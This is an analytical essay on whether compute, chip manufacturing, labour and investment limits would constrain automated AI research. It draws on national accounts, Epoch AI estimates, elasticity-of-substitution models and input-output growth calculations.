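# Physical and labour constraints on scaling automated AI research

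## What AI research is made from, and what it means for an input to limit it

AI research is the work of finding better ways to build and train AI systems, including new training methods and model designs, better data and faster code. Until recently people did nearly all of it. AI companies now give a growing share of the work to AI systems, and some aim to automate it completely. The shortage of human researchers, who take decades to raise and train, would then no longer limit research, because software can be copied in minutes. But every copy needs chips to run and more chips to test its ideas, and the factories that make chips take years to build. It is still unclear whether the supply of chips, equipment and skilled workers would hold automated research back. The answer affects whether AI progress could speed up within months or only at the pace of construction.

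### The inputs

Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers acquires an *automated researcher*, software that does a researcher's work, and wants to know how much more research it can do next year. It can begin by counting how many copies it can run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calculates this by dividing the computing available for running the software by the computing that one copy uses. If each copy uses ten high-end AI chips and the laboratory can spare 90,000 chips, it can run 9,000 copies, and its research workforce grows tenfold, to 10,000. If better algorithms reduce the requirement to five chips per copy, the same hardware can run 18,000 copies.

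Having ten times as many researchers doesn't by itself mean ten times as much research. Much of AI research consists of experiments in which a researcher thinks of a change to training, trains models with and without it, and compares them. If the computing power set aside for these experiments stays the same, ten times as many researchers have a tenth as much each.

For this reason Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, keep three inputs apart:

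- human researchers;
- *inference compute for research*, the computing that runs automated researchers;
- *experimental compute*, the computing that tests research ideas, as distinct from the final training run of a released model.

The total of these per year is the laboratory's *research capacity*. Writers often say "compute" without specifying whether they mean the computing that runs automated researchers or the computing used for experiments. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, covers only the first kind. The two uses compete, since a chip that is running an automated researcher can't train a test model at the same time. Experiments have so far taken the larger part. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

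Real laboratories are still some way from the invented one. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median comes to more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agents produce more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher works. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and is weak evidence of how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, so their time could become the scarce input.

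*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds data and processes that simply take time to the list of possible bottlenecks, but finds no direct evidence on how much the slow processes matter. Two of the economists behind the Cunningham paper review a similar list in a note published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming.

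Compute depends on physical infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, estimates that the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip that serves as the standard unit), with about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. That is about $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If the invented laboratory's 90,000 chips are H100s, running its 9,000 copies requires about $4.5 billion of capital and 140 megawatts, not counting any additional experiments. This infrastructure in turn depends on chip plants, the machines inside them, and the engineers, electricians and builders who put all of it up.

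### A ceiling, a speed limit or a delay

"Chips will limit AI research" can mean several things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

An input such as chips can limit the *level* of research, so that with a given stock of chips, research can't exceed some amount however many researchers the laboratory adds. It can also limit the *growth rate*, so that research keeps growing but, in the long run, no faster than the stock of chips. Or it can *delay* the same growth because someone has to build a plant or install the hardware first.

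Ceilings, speed limits and delays have very different consequences. A ceiling at a hundred times today's research is no obstacle for years. A speed limit of threefold growth a year still allows 27-fold growth in three years. If research would otherwise triple every year, a one-year delay leaves it at a third of what it would have been on any given date, but doesn't change the growth rate once growth begins. Delays therefore matter a great deal to whether progress could leap ahead within six months, but much less to what happens over the next fifteen years. While a delay lasts, it looks just like a ceiling, so evidence that nobody can make more chips this year is not evidence about whether they can in year four.

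The time it takes to install chips is a small, measurable example of delay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

A laboratory can also expand its research for a while by reallocating existing chips, even if no new ones are made. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less and can't grow 100-fold again. A similar limit applies when companies gain compute share from one another. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two leading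 developers hold 20% of the world's AI compute and expand 33% faster than the total. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry does.

### Stocks and flows

The chips in use at any moment are a *stock*, and the chips that factories make in a year are a *flow* into it. Each year's deliveries add to the earlier ones because laboratories keep chips for a long time. OpenAI, for example, mostly rents its chips on contracts that last several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

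If the installed stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the trend Epoch AI fitted to chip sales since 2022, the stock at the start of a year is about 30% of the stock at the end, so about 70% of the chips are less than a year old. The actual share is similar. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put total sales at about 6.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024 and 20 million a year later, so about two thirds of the later total was new.

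Now let factory output stop rising and stay at 70 a year, and ignore chips that wear out:

| Years after output stops rising | Output in the year | Stock at year-end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | 3.3-fold |
| 1 | 70 | 170 | 1.7-fold |
| 2 | 70 | 240 | 1.4-fold |
| 3 | 70 | 310 | 1.3-fold |
| 4 | 70 | 380 | 1.2-fold |

The stock nearly quadruples in four years even though no factory expands. Epoch AI likewise notes that flat spending on chips can still enlarge the stock for years. But on the old trend, the stock would have grown almost 120-fold over those four years. To stay on that trend, the factories would have to make 230 chips in the next year and 3.3 times as many the year after. Very fast growth in compute therefore requires very fast growth in the capacity to make it. Once wear is included, flat output eventually caps the stock. If every chip were retired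 after five years, the stock would level off at 350.

Changes in output affect the stock with a delay. Epoch AI more recently estimated that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If output growth in the example drops from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, the stock still grows 2.7-fold in the next year and 2.6-fold the year after, so a slowdown at the factories appears in sales well before it appears in data centres.

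Chip counts are also an imperfect guide to how many automated researchers can run. An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic, but running an agent also depends on memory and communication between chips. According to an estimate listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### When one input can stand in for another

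If experimental compute stays fixed while the number of researchers rises tenfold, the increase in research output depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu give reasons to expect that it could replace them well or poorly. More researchers could choose and design experiments more carefully, and learn from small experiments what would otherwise take large ones. But ideas eventually need testing, and the decisive tests may use a lot of compute whoever had the idea.

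Economists put a number on this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A laboratory that keeps its costs as low as possible will then raise its ratio of compute to researchers by $\sigma$%. Below 1 the inputs are *complements*, and above 1 they are *substitutes*. The standard formula that keeps $\sigma$ the same everywhere, which Whitfill and Wu also use, is

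$$Y=\left(a\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-a)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is research effort, $K$ is experimental compute, $L$ is research labour (humans plus automated researchers), and $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At $\sigma=1$ the formula is undefined, and $Y$ equals its limit, $K^{a}L^{1-a}$.

Give both inputs equal weight, keep $K$ at 1, and raise $L$ from 1. Research effort starts at 1 and goes to:

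| Elasticity | $L=10$ | $L=100$ | $L=1{,}000$ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

At 0.5 the formula reduces to $1/(0.5/K+0.5/L)$. As $L$ grows, the second term approaches zero while the first stays fixed, so effort never exceeds 2. This limit is what people mean by a *bottleneck*. In the invented laboratory, a tenfold increase in the workforce yields 1.8 times the research, and a further hundredfold increase raises that only to about 2 times.

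Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on research, but the row for 0.8 shows that the ceiling can be so high that a laboratory could multiply its research several times over before noticing it. Doubling $K$ also doubles the ceiling. Once labour is abundant, research effort grows at the same rate as experimental compute, so the complementarity that sets a ceiling when the number of chips is fixed limits only the growth rate when the number is rising.

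The evidence on the value of $\sigma$ is poor. Whitfill and Wu get 2.58 or about −0.10 from the same data, depending on how they define the compute input. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in choosing and running experiments, gives weak evidence of partial substitution. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 made better use of its experimental compute when it spent more inference on reasoning. The most expensive set-up cost 53% more in total than the model's ordinary maximum setting and was 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this last increase in spending may have gained nothing.

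### How fast the total grows

Research capacity combines different kinds of inputs, so its growth has to be some weighted average of their growth rates. Under certain conditions, the right weights are *cost shares*, the fraction of research spending that goes to each input.

Suppose experimental compute takes 60% of a laboratory's budget. One percent more of it costs 0.6% of the budget. A laboratory that spends well has already shifted money around until the last dollar buys the same amount of research wherever it goes. If doubling every input doubles research effort (constant returns to scale), then 0.6% more money buys 0.6% more research. So 1% more experimental compute raises research effort by 0.6%, and the same reasoning applies to every other input. Cunningham and colleagues write the result as

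$$g_R=S_L\,g_L+S_E\,g_E+S_K\,g_K$$

where $g$ is a growth rate, $S$ a cost share, and the subscripts stand for human researchers ($L$), experimental compute ($E$) and inference compute for research ($K$, a different use of the letter from the one above). With shares of 33%, 60% and 7%, a period in which the number of researchers stays flat, experimental compute grows 10% and inference compute grows 40% gives 6% plus 2.8%, or 8.8% in total. An input can grow very fast and barely move the total while its share is small.

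The rule is reliable only for small changes, because large ones can change the shares themselves. Labour starts with a share of one half in every row of the table above. Applying that share to a tenfold increase in labour predicts 3.2 each time, which is right only at an elasticity of 1. By the time $L$ reaches 10, labour's share of the contribution has fallen to 9% at an elasticity of 0.5 and risen to 76% at an elasticity of 2. Anyone who uses the rule over several years of fast change therefore has to keep updating the shares. This is not yet possible for inference, the fastest-growing input, because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on it for research. They assume its share is still low and take total research input to have roughly tripled each year, in line with headcount and chips. If the share is already substantial, that figure is too low.

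The rule can also fail because laboratories don't, or can't, choose the cheapest mix of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending still reflects what a company believes each input is worth. That is a fair argument when a company misjudges an input's value, but it is weaker when inputs are rationed. A laboratory that would buy twice as many chips at the going price, but can't get them, spends less on chips than their value to its research would justify. The cost share then understates how much the laboratory would gain from having more. This is most likely to happen when chips are scarce, which is also when the cost share matters.

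One can estimate the growth of research inputs without the shares by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. This requires a price index for AI research, and no existing index fits, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not.

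## What national accounts show about investment in computing equipment

The US government publishes quarterly figures on how much computing equipment businesses buy. These figures are part of the national accounts, the statistics used to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), which is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. The accounts don't include the number of chips bought, but they cover the whole economy, adjust for price changes, and measure the size of the economy that has to pay for the chips.

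### Where AI appears in the accounts

AI investment falls into four categories. Servers, including their AI chips, count as computers and peripheral equipment, which is part of *information-processing equipment* along with communications gear and similar devices. Data-centre buildings count as structures. The other two categories are software and research and development (R&D), and R&D includes training new models.

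Most of the cost of a data centre enters the accounts as equipment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, put the cost of deploying a single rack of 72 Nvidia AI chips and 36 ordinary processors at about $4.5 million. Roughly two thirds of that pays for the rack itself, and the rest for land, building, electrical systems and cooling.

If Amazon buys such a rack and rents it to OpenAI to train a model, Amazon's purchase counts as equipment investment, and OpenAI's rent counts towards the value of its R&D investment. Adding equipment and R&D together to get a total for AI therefore counts part of the hardware's cost twice.

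### The latest figures

The series that analysts cite most combines information-processing equipment with software. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026), this investment rose 15.7%, from $1,194 billion in 2024 to $1,381 billion in 2025, after rises of 3.0% and 7.4% in the previous two years. The Bureau's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* (2026) gives an annual rate of $1,562 billion for the first quarter of 2026, 19% above a year earlier. If GDP was roughly $29 trillion in 2024, $31 trillion in 2025 and $32 trillion in early 2026, this investment rose from 4.1% of GDP to 4.5% and then to 4.9%.

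Most of this money buys software, much of which has little to do with AI. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that spending on software was about three times spending on computers in the first half of 2025. But spending on computers is growing much faster than the total. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that it was 35% higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and 73% higher in the first quarter of 2026. By its estimates, spending on other information-processing equipment grew by only 9% in the year to late 2025, reaching an annual rate of $359 billion.

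*Real* investment corrects for price changes, so that it measures quantity. Carpinelli and colleagues give these real growth rates for 2025:

| Category | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 104% | 62% | 46% |
| Other information-processing equipment | 43% | −13% | −14% |
| Software | 19% | 27% | 3% |
| All three together | 36% | 20% | 5% |

These are annualised rates, which show how much a category would grow over a year if it grew at the same rate in all four quarters. The 104% for computers corresponds to growth of about 20% within the quarter.

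Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives annualised real growth for the third quarter of 2026 of 37.4% for information-processing equipment, 9.6% for software and 7.5% for R&D. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, gives the same 37.4% for computers and related equipment. If the figure covers all information-processing equipment, and the slower-growing part of it has stayed slow, computers grew much faster than 37%. Both articles use the government's first estimate for the quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been higher than first estimated. A revision that large is a reason not to read much into one quarter.

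Investment in computing equipment and software is now about the same share of GDP as at the peak of the late-1990s computing boom, when it reached between 4.5% and 5%. Carpinelli and colleagues found that this spending, unadjusted for price changes, grew faster in the first quarter of 2025 than at any time since IBM launched its personal computer in the 1980s, including during the 1990s boom. Some of that growth may have come from companies buying early to avoid tariffs.

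The history of semiconductors also shows that a country can get far more computing without spending a larger share of its income on it. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, point out that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable for decades while its output soared, because each generation of chips cost much less per unit of performance. Since 2024 the share has been rising, so the growth in computing now comes from higher spending as well as falling prices.

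### What the accounts blur

National accounts have no separate category for AI investment. In the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that the computer category also includes ordinary office machines. One way to estimate AI investment is to extend the pre-2023 trend in computer investment and treat everything above it as the AI build-out. Soto and colleagues warn that this method becomes less reliable every year, as other factors move computer purchases away from the old trend.

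Renting makes investment figures even harder to interpret. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a bundle of software, data and computing, much of which companies now buy as a cloud service. Statisticians attribute investment in servers to their owner. A company that rents them by the hour is recorded as buying a service, so it appears to have no AI capital. A 2025 revision of the international accounting rules changes this for long contracts in which the customer has dedicated hardware and bears the risk of owning it, but not for pay-per-use access. Renting has little effect on the national total for chips, because the cloud company's purchase is counted anyway, but it makes research capacity much harder to measure. AI laboratories rent much of their computing, and the accounts don't separate the servers they use for research from those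 they use to answer customers' questions.

When a US company buys a foreign-made server for $1 million, investment and imports both rise by $1 million and GDP stays the same, because nobody in the United States produced the server. Early commentary on the boom often failed to subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues quote the economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to information-processing equipment and software. After subtracting imports, they find that technology investment contributed about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to annualised GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, around a fifth of the total. The subtraction matters for explaining US economic growth but has little bearing on research, because an imported chip runs experiments as well as a domestic one. Investment before subtracting imports is therefore the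 better measure of how much computing the country is adding.

The correction for prices is less certain. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026) shows the price of equipment and software falling by just 0.4% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates imply that a year's use of one H100-equivalent cost about $26,500 in 2024 and $20,500 in 2025, a drop of 23%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the official index includes software and office computers. The 73% rise in spending on computers bought 73% more computing if prices were flat, but about 2.2 times as much if they fell by 23%. The larger figure is close to the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for additions of AI chips.

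Even the 23% fall is uncertain. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each type of chip constant over time, so in their data computing gets cheaper only when buyers move to newer chips. If rents have risen because chips are scarce, the true fall is smaller. It could also be larger, because H100-equivalents leave out improvements in memory and communication.

Then there is company capital spending, the figure that appears most often in the news. Carpinelli and colleagues add it up for eight large technology companies and get $245 billion for 2024 and more than $275 billion for the first nine months of 2025. It differs from the accounts in several ways:

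- It covers a company's purchases worldwide, while the accounts cover investment in the United States. Most estimates place about half of the world's data-centre capacity there.
- It includes land, which isn't part of GDP because nobody produces it, as well as warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.
- It leaves out investment by everyone else, including the owners of data centres that the large companies lease. Soto and colleagues expect the figure to understate the build-out more and more as leasing spreads.

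So a jump in capital spending needn't show up as an equal jump in US investment.

### Counting AI on its own

Because the official categories hide so much, Korinek and McKelvey built a separate estimate. They start from projections of the electricity that US data centres use for AI. From the power draw of each type of chip they work out how many hours the chips ran, and they multiply those hours by the lowest contract rents they could find. That gives the yearly value of AI computing, whether companies use their own chips or rent them:

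| Year | Value of US AI computing | Average H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million |

The value grew by 142% in 2025 and the quantity of computing by 214%. These figures are the basis for the claim that AI's underlying capacity is more than doubling every year while conventional statistics show moderate economic growth.

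The US level in the last row looks too high. Epoch AI's estimates imply that an average of about 11 million at most were running worldwide that year, so the US figure would leave almost none for other countries. The growth rate is more believable. Korinek and McKelvey also used chip sales to make a worldwide estimate, in which the value of computing grew by 166% in 2025, somewhat faster than in the US series.

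Estimates adjusted for quality are much larger. The price per token (roughly a word fragment) of AI output at a fixed level of benchmark performance fell about 35-fold a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a comparable result fell about 16-fold. Combined with a 2.4-fold rise in spending, this implies a 39-fold increase in the output of AI systems that serve users. For training and research, the estimate is a ninefold increase, based on threefold growth in computing and algorithms that need about two thirds less computing each year. The overall index, which weights the two halves equally, rises about 24-fold in 2025.

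Only the threefold figure is relevant to the supply of chips. The rest comes from better software and depends on the assumption that benchmark scores track usefulness, which Korinek and McKelvey call uncertain. Their "AI GDP" treats the AI sector as if it were a separate country that imports labour and electricity. For 2025 it comes to $251 billion at current prices, about the revenue of US passenger airlines. At 2023 prices it comes to $31 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy, though nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices.

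The simplest reason AI computing shows up so little in GDP is that it is still small. Its value rose by $129 billion in 2025, about 0.4% of GDP, so it would have added less than half a percentage point to growth even if all of it had counted as final output. Much of it doesn't, because other businesses use it to make something else. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that their quality adjustment could add at most 4 percentage points to growth in 2025, if every improvement passed straight through to final goods. The official statistics show nothing like that, so either the improvements haven't yet done much for the rest of the economy or the statistics don't capture them. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that today's measurement errors are large enough to change the headline figures much.

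### Official statistics on chip plants

The Federal Reserve publishes monthly indexes of production, capacity and utilisation for US makers of semiconductors and other electronic components. Capacity is the most that existing plants could keep producing on a realistic work schedule, and utilisation is actual output as a percentage of that. If utilisation is 75%, existing plants could raise output by a third without any new ones.

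Soto and colleagues suggest following the production index alongside capital spending. If both rise, supply is expanding to meet the demand from AI. This is a poor test for leading-edge chips because most of the plants are in Asia, though some in the United States have begun production. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung run most of the plants. If TSMC doubled its output in Taiwan and American companies bought all of it, US investment in computers would rise sharply, but the Federal Reserve's indexes wouldn't change.

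The indexes also lump AI processors together with circuit boards, connectors and capacitors, so idle connector plants can hide a shortage of processors. The definition of capacity assumes that plants can get the materials they need, so a factory that stands half idle because a supplier can't deliver appears to have spare capacity, even though it couldn't make more chips. The indexes can show whether US plants are expanding, which will be more useful for tracking AI chips if more of them are made in the US.

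Foreign prices are a better guide to scarcity for now. Soto and colleagues use South Korean export prices for memory chips because Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's ordinary computer memory and most of its high-bandwidth memory. High-bandwidth memory is stacked and sits beside the processor in an AI chip. A sharp rise in these export prices suggests that buyers want more memory than the plants can make, but it doesn't show how long the plants will need to catch up.

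### Running out of GDP

Even if factories could make unlimited chips, someone would have to pay for them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025, according to a Financial Times count made after first-quarter earnings and reported by Tom's Hardware. By July, Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Fortune and SiliconANGLE.

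Against a US GDP of $32 trillion, $725 billion is 2.3%. Suppose GDP grows by 6% a year before correcting for inflation, about the rate in the third quarter of 2026. The time it takes for spending to reach a given share of GDP is then

$$t=\frac{\ln(\text{target share}/2.3\%)}{\ln\big((1+g)/1.06\big)}$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth of capital spending. Counting from 2026, this gives:

| Growth of capital spending | Years to 5% of GDP | Years to 10% | Years to 20% |
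|---|---|---|---|
| 77% a year | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 40% a year | 2.8 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 20% a year | 6.4 | 12.0 | 17.6 |

If their spending grew 77% a year, the four companies would spend $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. Full-year spending would stay below 5% of GDP for one more year, below 10% for two and below 20% for four. Starting from $750 billion, to allow for later increases in the plans, would move the date of reaching each threshold forward by less than a month. The growth rate in the lowest row is close to the 20% a year that Bontadini and colleagues expect for worldwide AI chip revenue in their base case, which rises from $180 billion in 2025 to about $1.1 trillion in 2035.

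None of these shares is a hard limit. But all private fixed investment in the United States, including housing, is a little under a fifth of GDP, so four companies investing 20% of GDP would be spending more than all businesses and home buyers do now. Long before reaching that level, they would have to bid workers and materials away from other uses. Rainey says this is already happening, and blames data centres for the 3.3% fall in housing investment in the third quarter of 2026. Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates for the same fall and notes that housing investment has dropped in six of the last seven quarters. Mortgage rates seem the more likely main cause, although heavy borrowing for data centres could be helping to keep them high.

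Comparing worldwide spending with US GDP is also a little unfair, because the companies build in many countries and foreign workers and factories make most of the hardware. The same $725 billion is only 0.6% of world output, which is about $120 trillion. But with growth this fast, using a base almost four times larger adds only 2.6 years to every entry in the top row.

A more serious reply is that AI could make the economy grow faster, but this would keep the share constant only if GDP grew as fast as the spending, by 77% a year. Slower growth would only delay the point at which the share reaches 20%. Adding Korinek and McKelvey's upper estimate of 4 percentage points to GDP growth would delay it by four months, and even GDP growth of 20% a year would delay it by only 16 months.

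Companies can also fund investment from revenue. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the $4.5 million rack rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year at published prices and costs about $0.2 million a year to run, so a fully used rack earns back its cost in less than a year. They conclude that the yearly sales of new data centres could be about as large as the spending on them. But large customers pay less than published prices, and much of the rent comes from AI companies that still have to find customers of their own. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that worldwide sales of AI software and services, including the AI part of cloud rental, came to $72 billion in 2025, well under half of what buyers paid for AI chips alone. That estimate excludes what companies like Meta earn by using AI in their own products, so the real gap between AI revenue and chip spending is smaller,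 but probably still large.

AI revenue also has to come out of somebody's income. If AI sales matched capital spending at 20% of US GDP and the customers were American, they would be spending a fifth of the national income on AI. The obvious source of that much money is wages, which are about half of GDP. So revenue could fund spending at that level if AI took over a large share of paid work across the whole economy. Automating AI research wouldn't be enough, because it is a tiny part of that work.

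The ceiling still leaves room for a lot of growth in compute. If computing keeps getting 23% cheaper each year, spending that grows by 77% a year buys 2.3 times as much new compute each year as the year before, and about 28 times as much in 2030 as in 2026. If spending then hits its limit and grows only with GDP, purchases of new compute would still rise by 37% a year. These figures are somewhat too high, because part of the money goes on buildings and power equipment, which don't get cheaper in the same way. They also hold only if chip makers can deliver that much hardware without raising prices.

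## How fast factories could multiply: evidence from input-output tables

To deliver more hardware, chip makers need more plants. The plants need machinery, concrete and electricity, and the industries that supply these also need machinery and electricity. *Input-output tables* show what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar's worth of output. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

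The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest steady rate at which an economy described in this way can grow, with given production methods, if it reinvests everything it makes. This is called the *von Neumann growth rate*.

### An economy of machines and chips

Imagine an economy that makes only machines and chips, and needs no workers. Making one machine a year takes one machine and one chip to control it. Making one chip a year takes two machines. A tenth of all machines and chips wear out each year. With 400 machines and 200 chips, this economy can do the following:

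| | Machines | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| In use at the start of the year | 400 | 200 |
| Made during the year | 200 | 100 |
| Needed to replace worn-out ones | 40 | 20 |
| Left over for expansion | 160 | 80 |
| Growth | 40% | 40% |

Both stocks grow by 40%, so the next year starts with the same mix and growth can continue at that rate. Other mixes can't keep growing evenly. Suppose the economy has 400 machines and 300 chips, and uses 300 of the machines to make 300 more machines and the other 100 to make 50 chips. After replacements, the stock of machines grows by 65% and the stock of chips by less than 7%, leaving many of the new machines without a chip to control them. In this example the idle machines can switch to making chips the next day, which real factories can't do.

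The growth rate depends on how much equipment each product requires. If making a chip required four machines instead of two, the highest steady growth rate would fall from 40% to 29%.

With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

where $x$ lists the yearly output of every industry. $Ax$ is the material that production uses up, $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment, and $gBx$ is the new equipment needed to expand every industry at the rate $g$. Each entry of $B$ gives the stock of one good that an industry must have in place per unit of yearly output. Rearranging gives

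$$(I-A-D)^{-1}B\,x=\frac{1}{g}\,x$$

The matrix on the left turns one list of outputs into another, usually with different proportions. A list that it only rescales is an *eigenvector*, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. In steady growth, the proportions between industries stay fixed, so $x$ must be an eigenvector, with eigenvalue $1/g$. Under mild conditions, only the largest eigenvalue belongs to a mix in which every industry has positive output. In the example that eigenvalue is 2.5, so $g$ is 1/2.5, or 40%. The other eigenvalue is ruled out because its mix includes a negative number of chips.

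### The calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumed that robots and AI systems do all the work, but that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods. His tables cover 398 industries in 2017, the latest year for which such detailed tables are available. Capital stocks and depreciation rates come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Private equipment and buildings are worth about $27 trillion, and Binder adds roughly $7 trillion for roads, water systems and public power plants.

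In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time workers. Replacing any worker also requires computing, whether or not the job is physical. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces 130 workers. Physical labour then becomes very cheap. If labour is valued at $30 an hour, a robot body does enough work to cover its own price in about six weeks.

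The results also depend on how many hours factories run, for which Binder uses Census Bureau surveys of manufacturing plants. "Full production" means no idle capacity within existing shifts, and "emergency" means running around the clock, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance. These are the growth rates per year after his revision of May 2026, with each row adding a further cost to the row above:

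| | Current utilisation | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Resource depletion | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These rates compound continuously. At 0.56 a year, the economy grows by 75% in a year and doubles in 1.2 years. It doubles in 0.9 years at 0.79 and in 2.2 years at 0.32.

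Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because it invests so little. Binder points out that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most investment replaces worn-out capital. Investing much more would be pointless at present because nobody would be available to staff the extra factories.

Robots and compute lower the emergency rate only from 0.85 to 0.79, because robot manufacturing makes up just 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix and data centres just 0.5%. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and the work took ten times as much computing, the rate would fall to 0.46.

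Depletion matters because faster growth pushes miners and drillers into poorer deposits, where they need more equipment per tonne. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital over the first few doublings, and other metal ores about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a much larger problem, because remaining reserves could support only about one doubling of the capital stock. The table allows for depletion by doubling the capital needed for mining and drilling.

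That allowance looks too small. When Binder replaces fossil fuels entirely, he gets an emergency rate of 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, or 0.50 with nuclear power, both at projected 2030 costs. The lags described next would reduce both to roughly 0.4. A reader objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

Lags slow growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. If a good waits $\tau$ years before entering use in an economy growing at rate $g$, the economy is $e^{g\tau}$ times larger by the time the good is ready, and the capital requirement for that good rises by the same factor. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, six months raises the capital requirement for structures by about a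 third. Builders add materials gradually, so an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction, which is short for many large plants. But a wait of two years for structures would still allow growth of 0.48 a year, before accounting for depletion.

**Consumption** takes output away from reinvestment. Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society would save if it weighed present against future consumption:

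$$g_c=\frac{g-\rho}{\eta}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate with everything reinvested, $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Binder's figures fit a $\rho$ of about 0.1 and an $\eta$ of about 1.5. The economy then reinvests a little over half of its net output, far more than the United States does now. This is the least certain step, because the saving rate is a choice. Binder thinks competition would push the rate up, since within two years a country that reinvests everything would have about twice the output of an initially equal rival that reinvests half.

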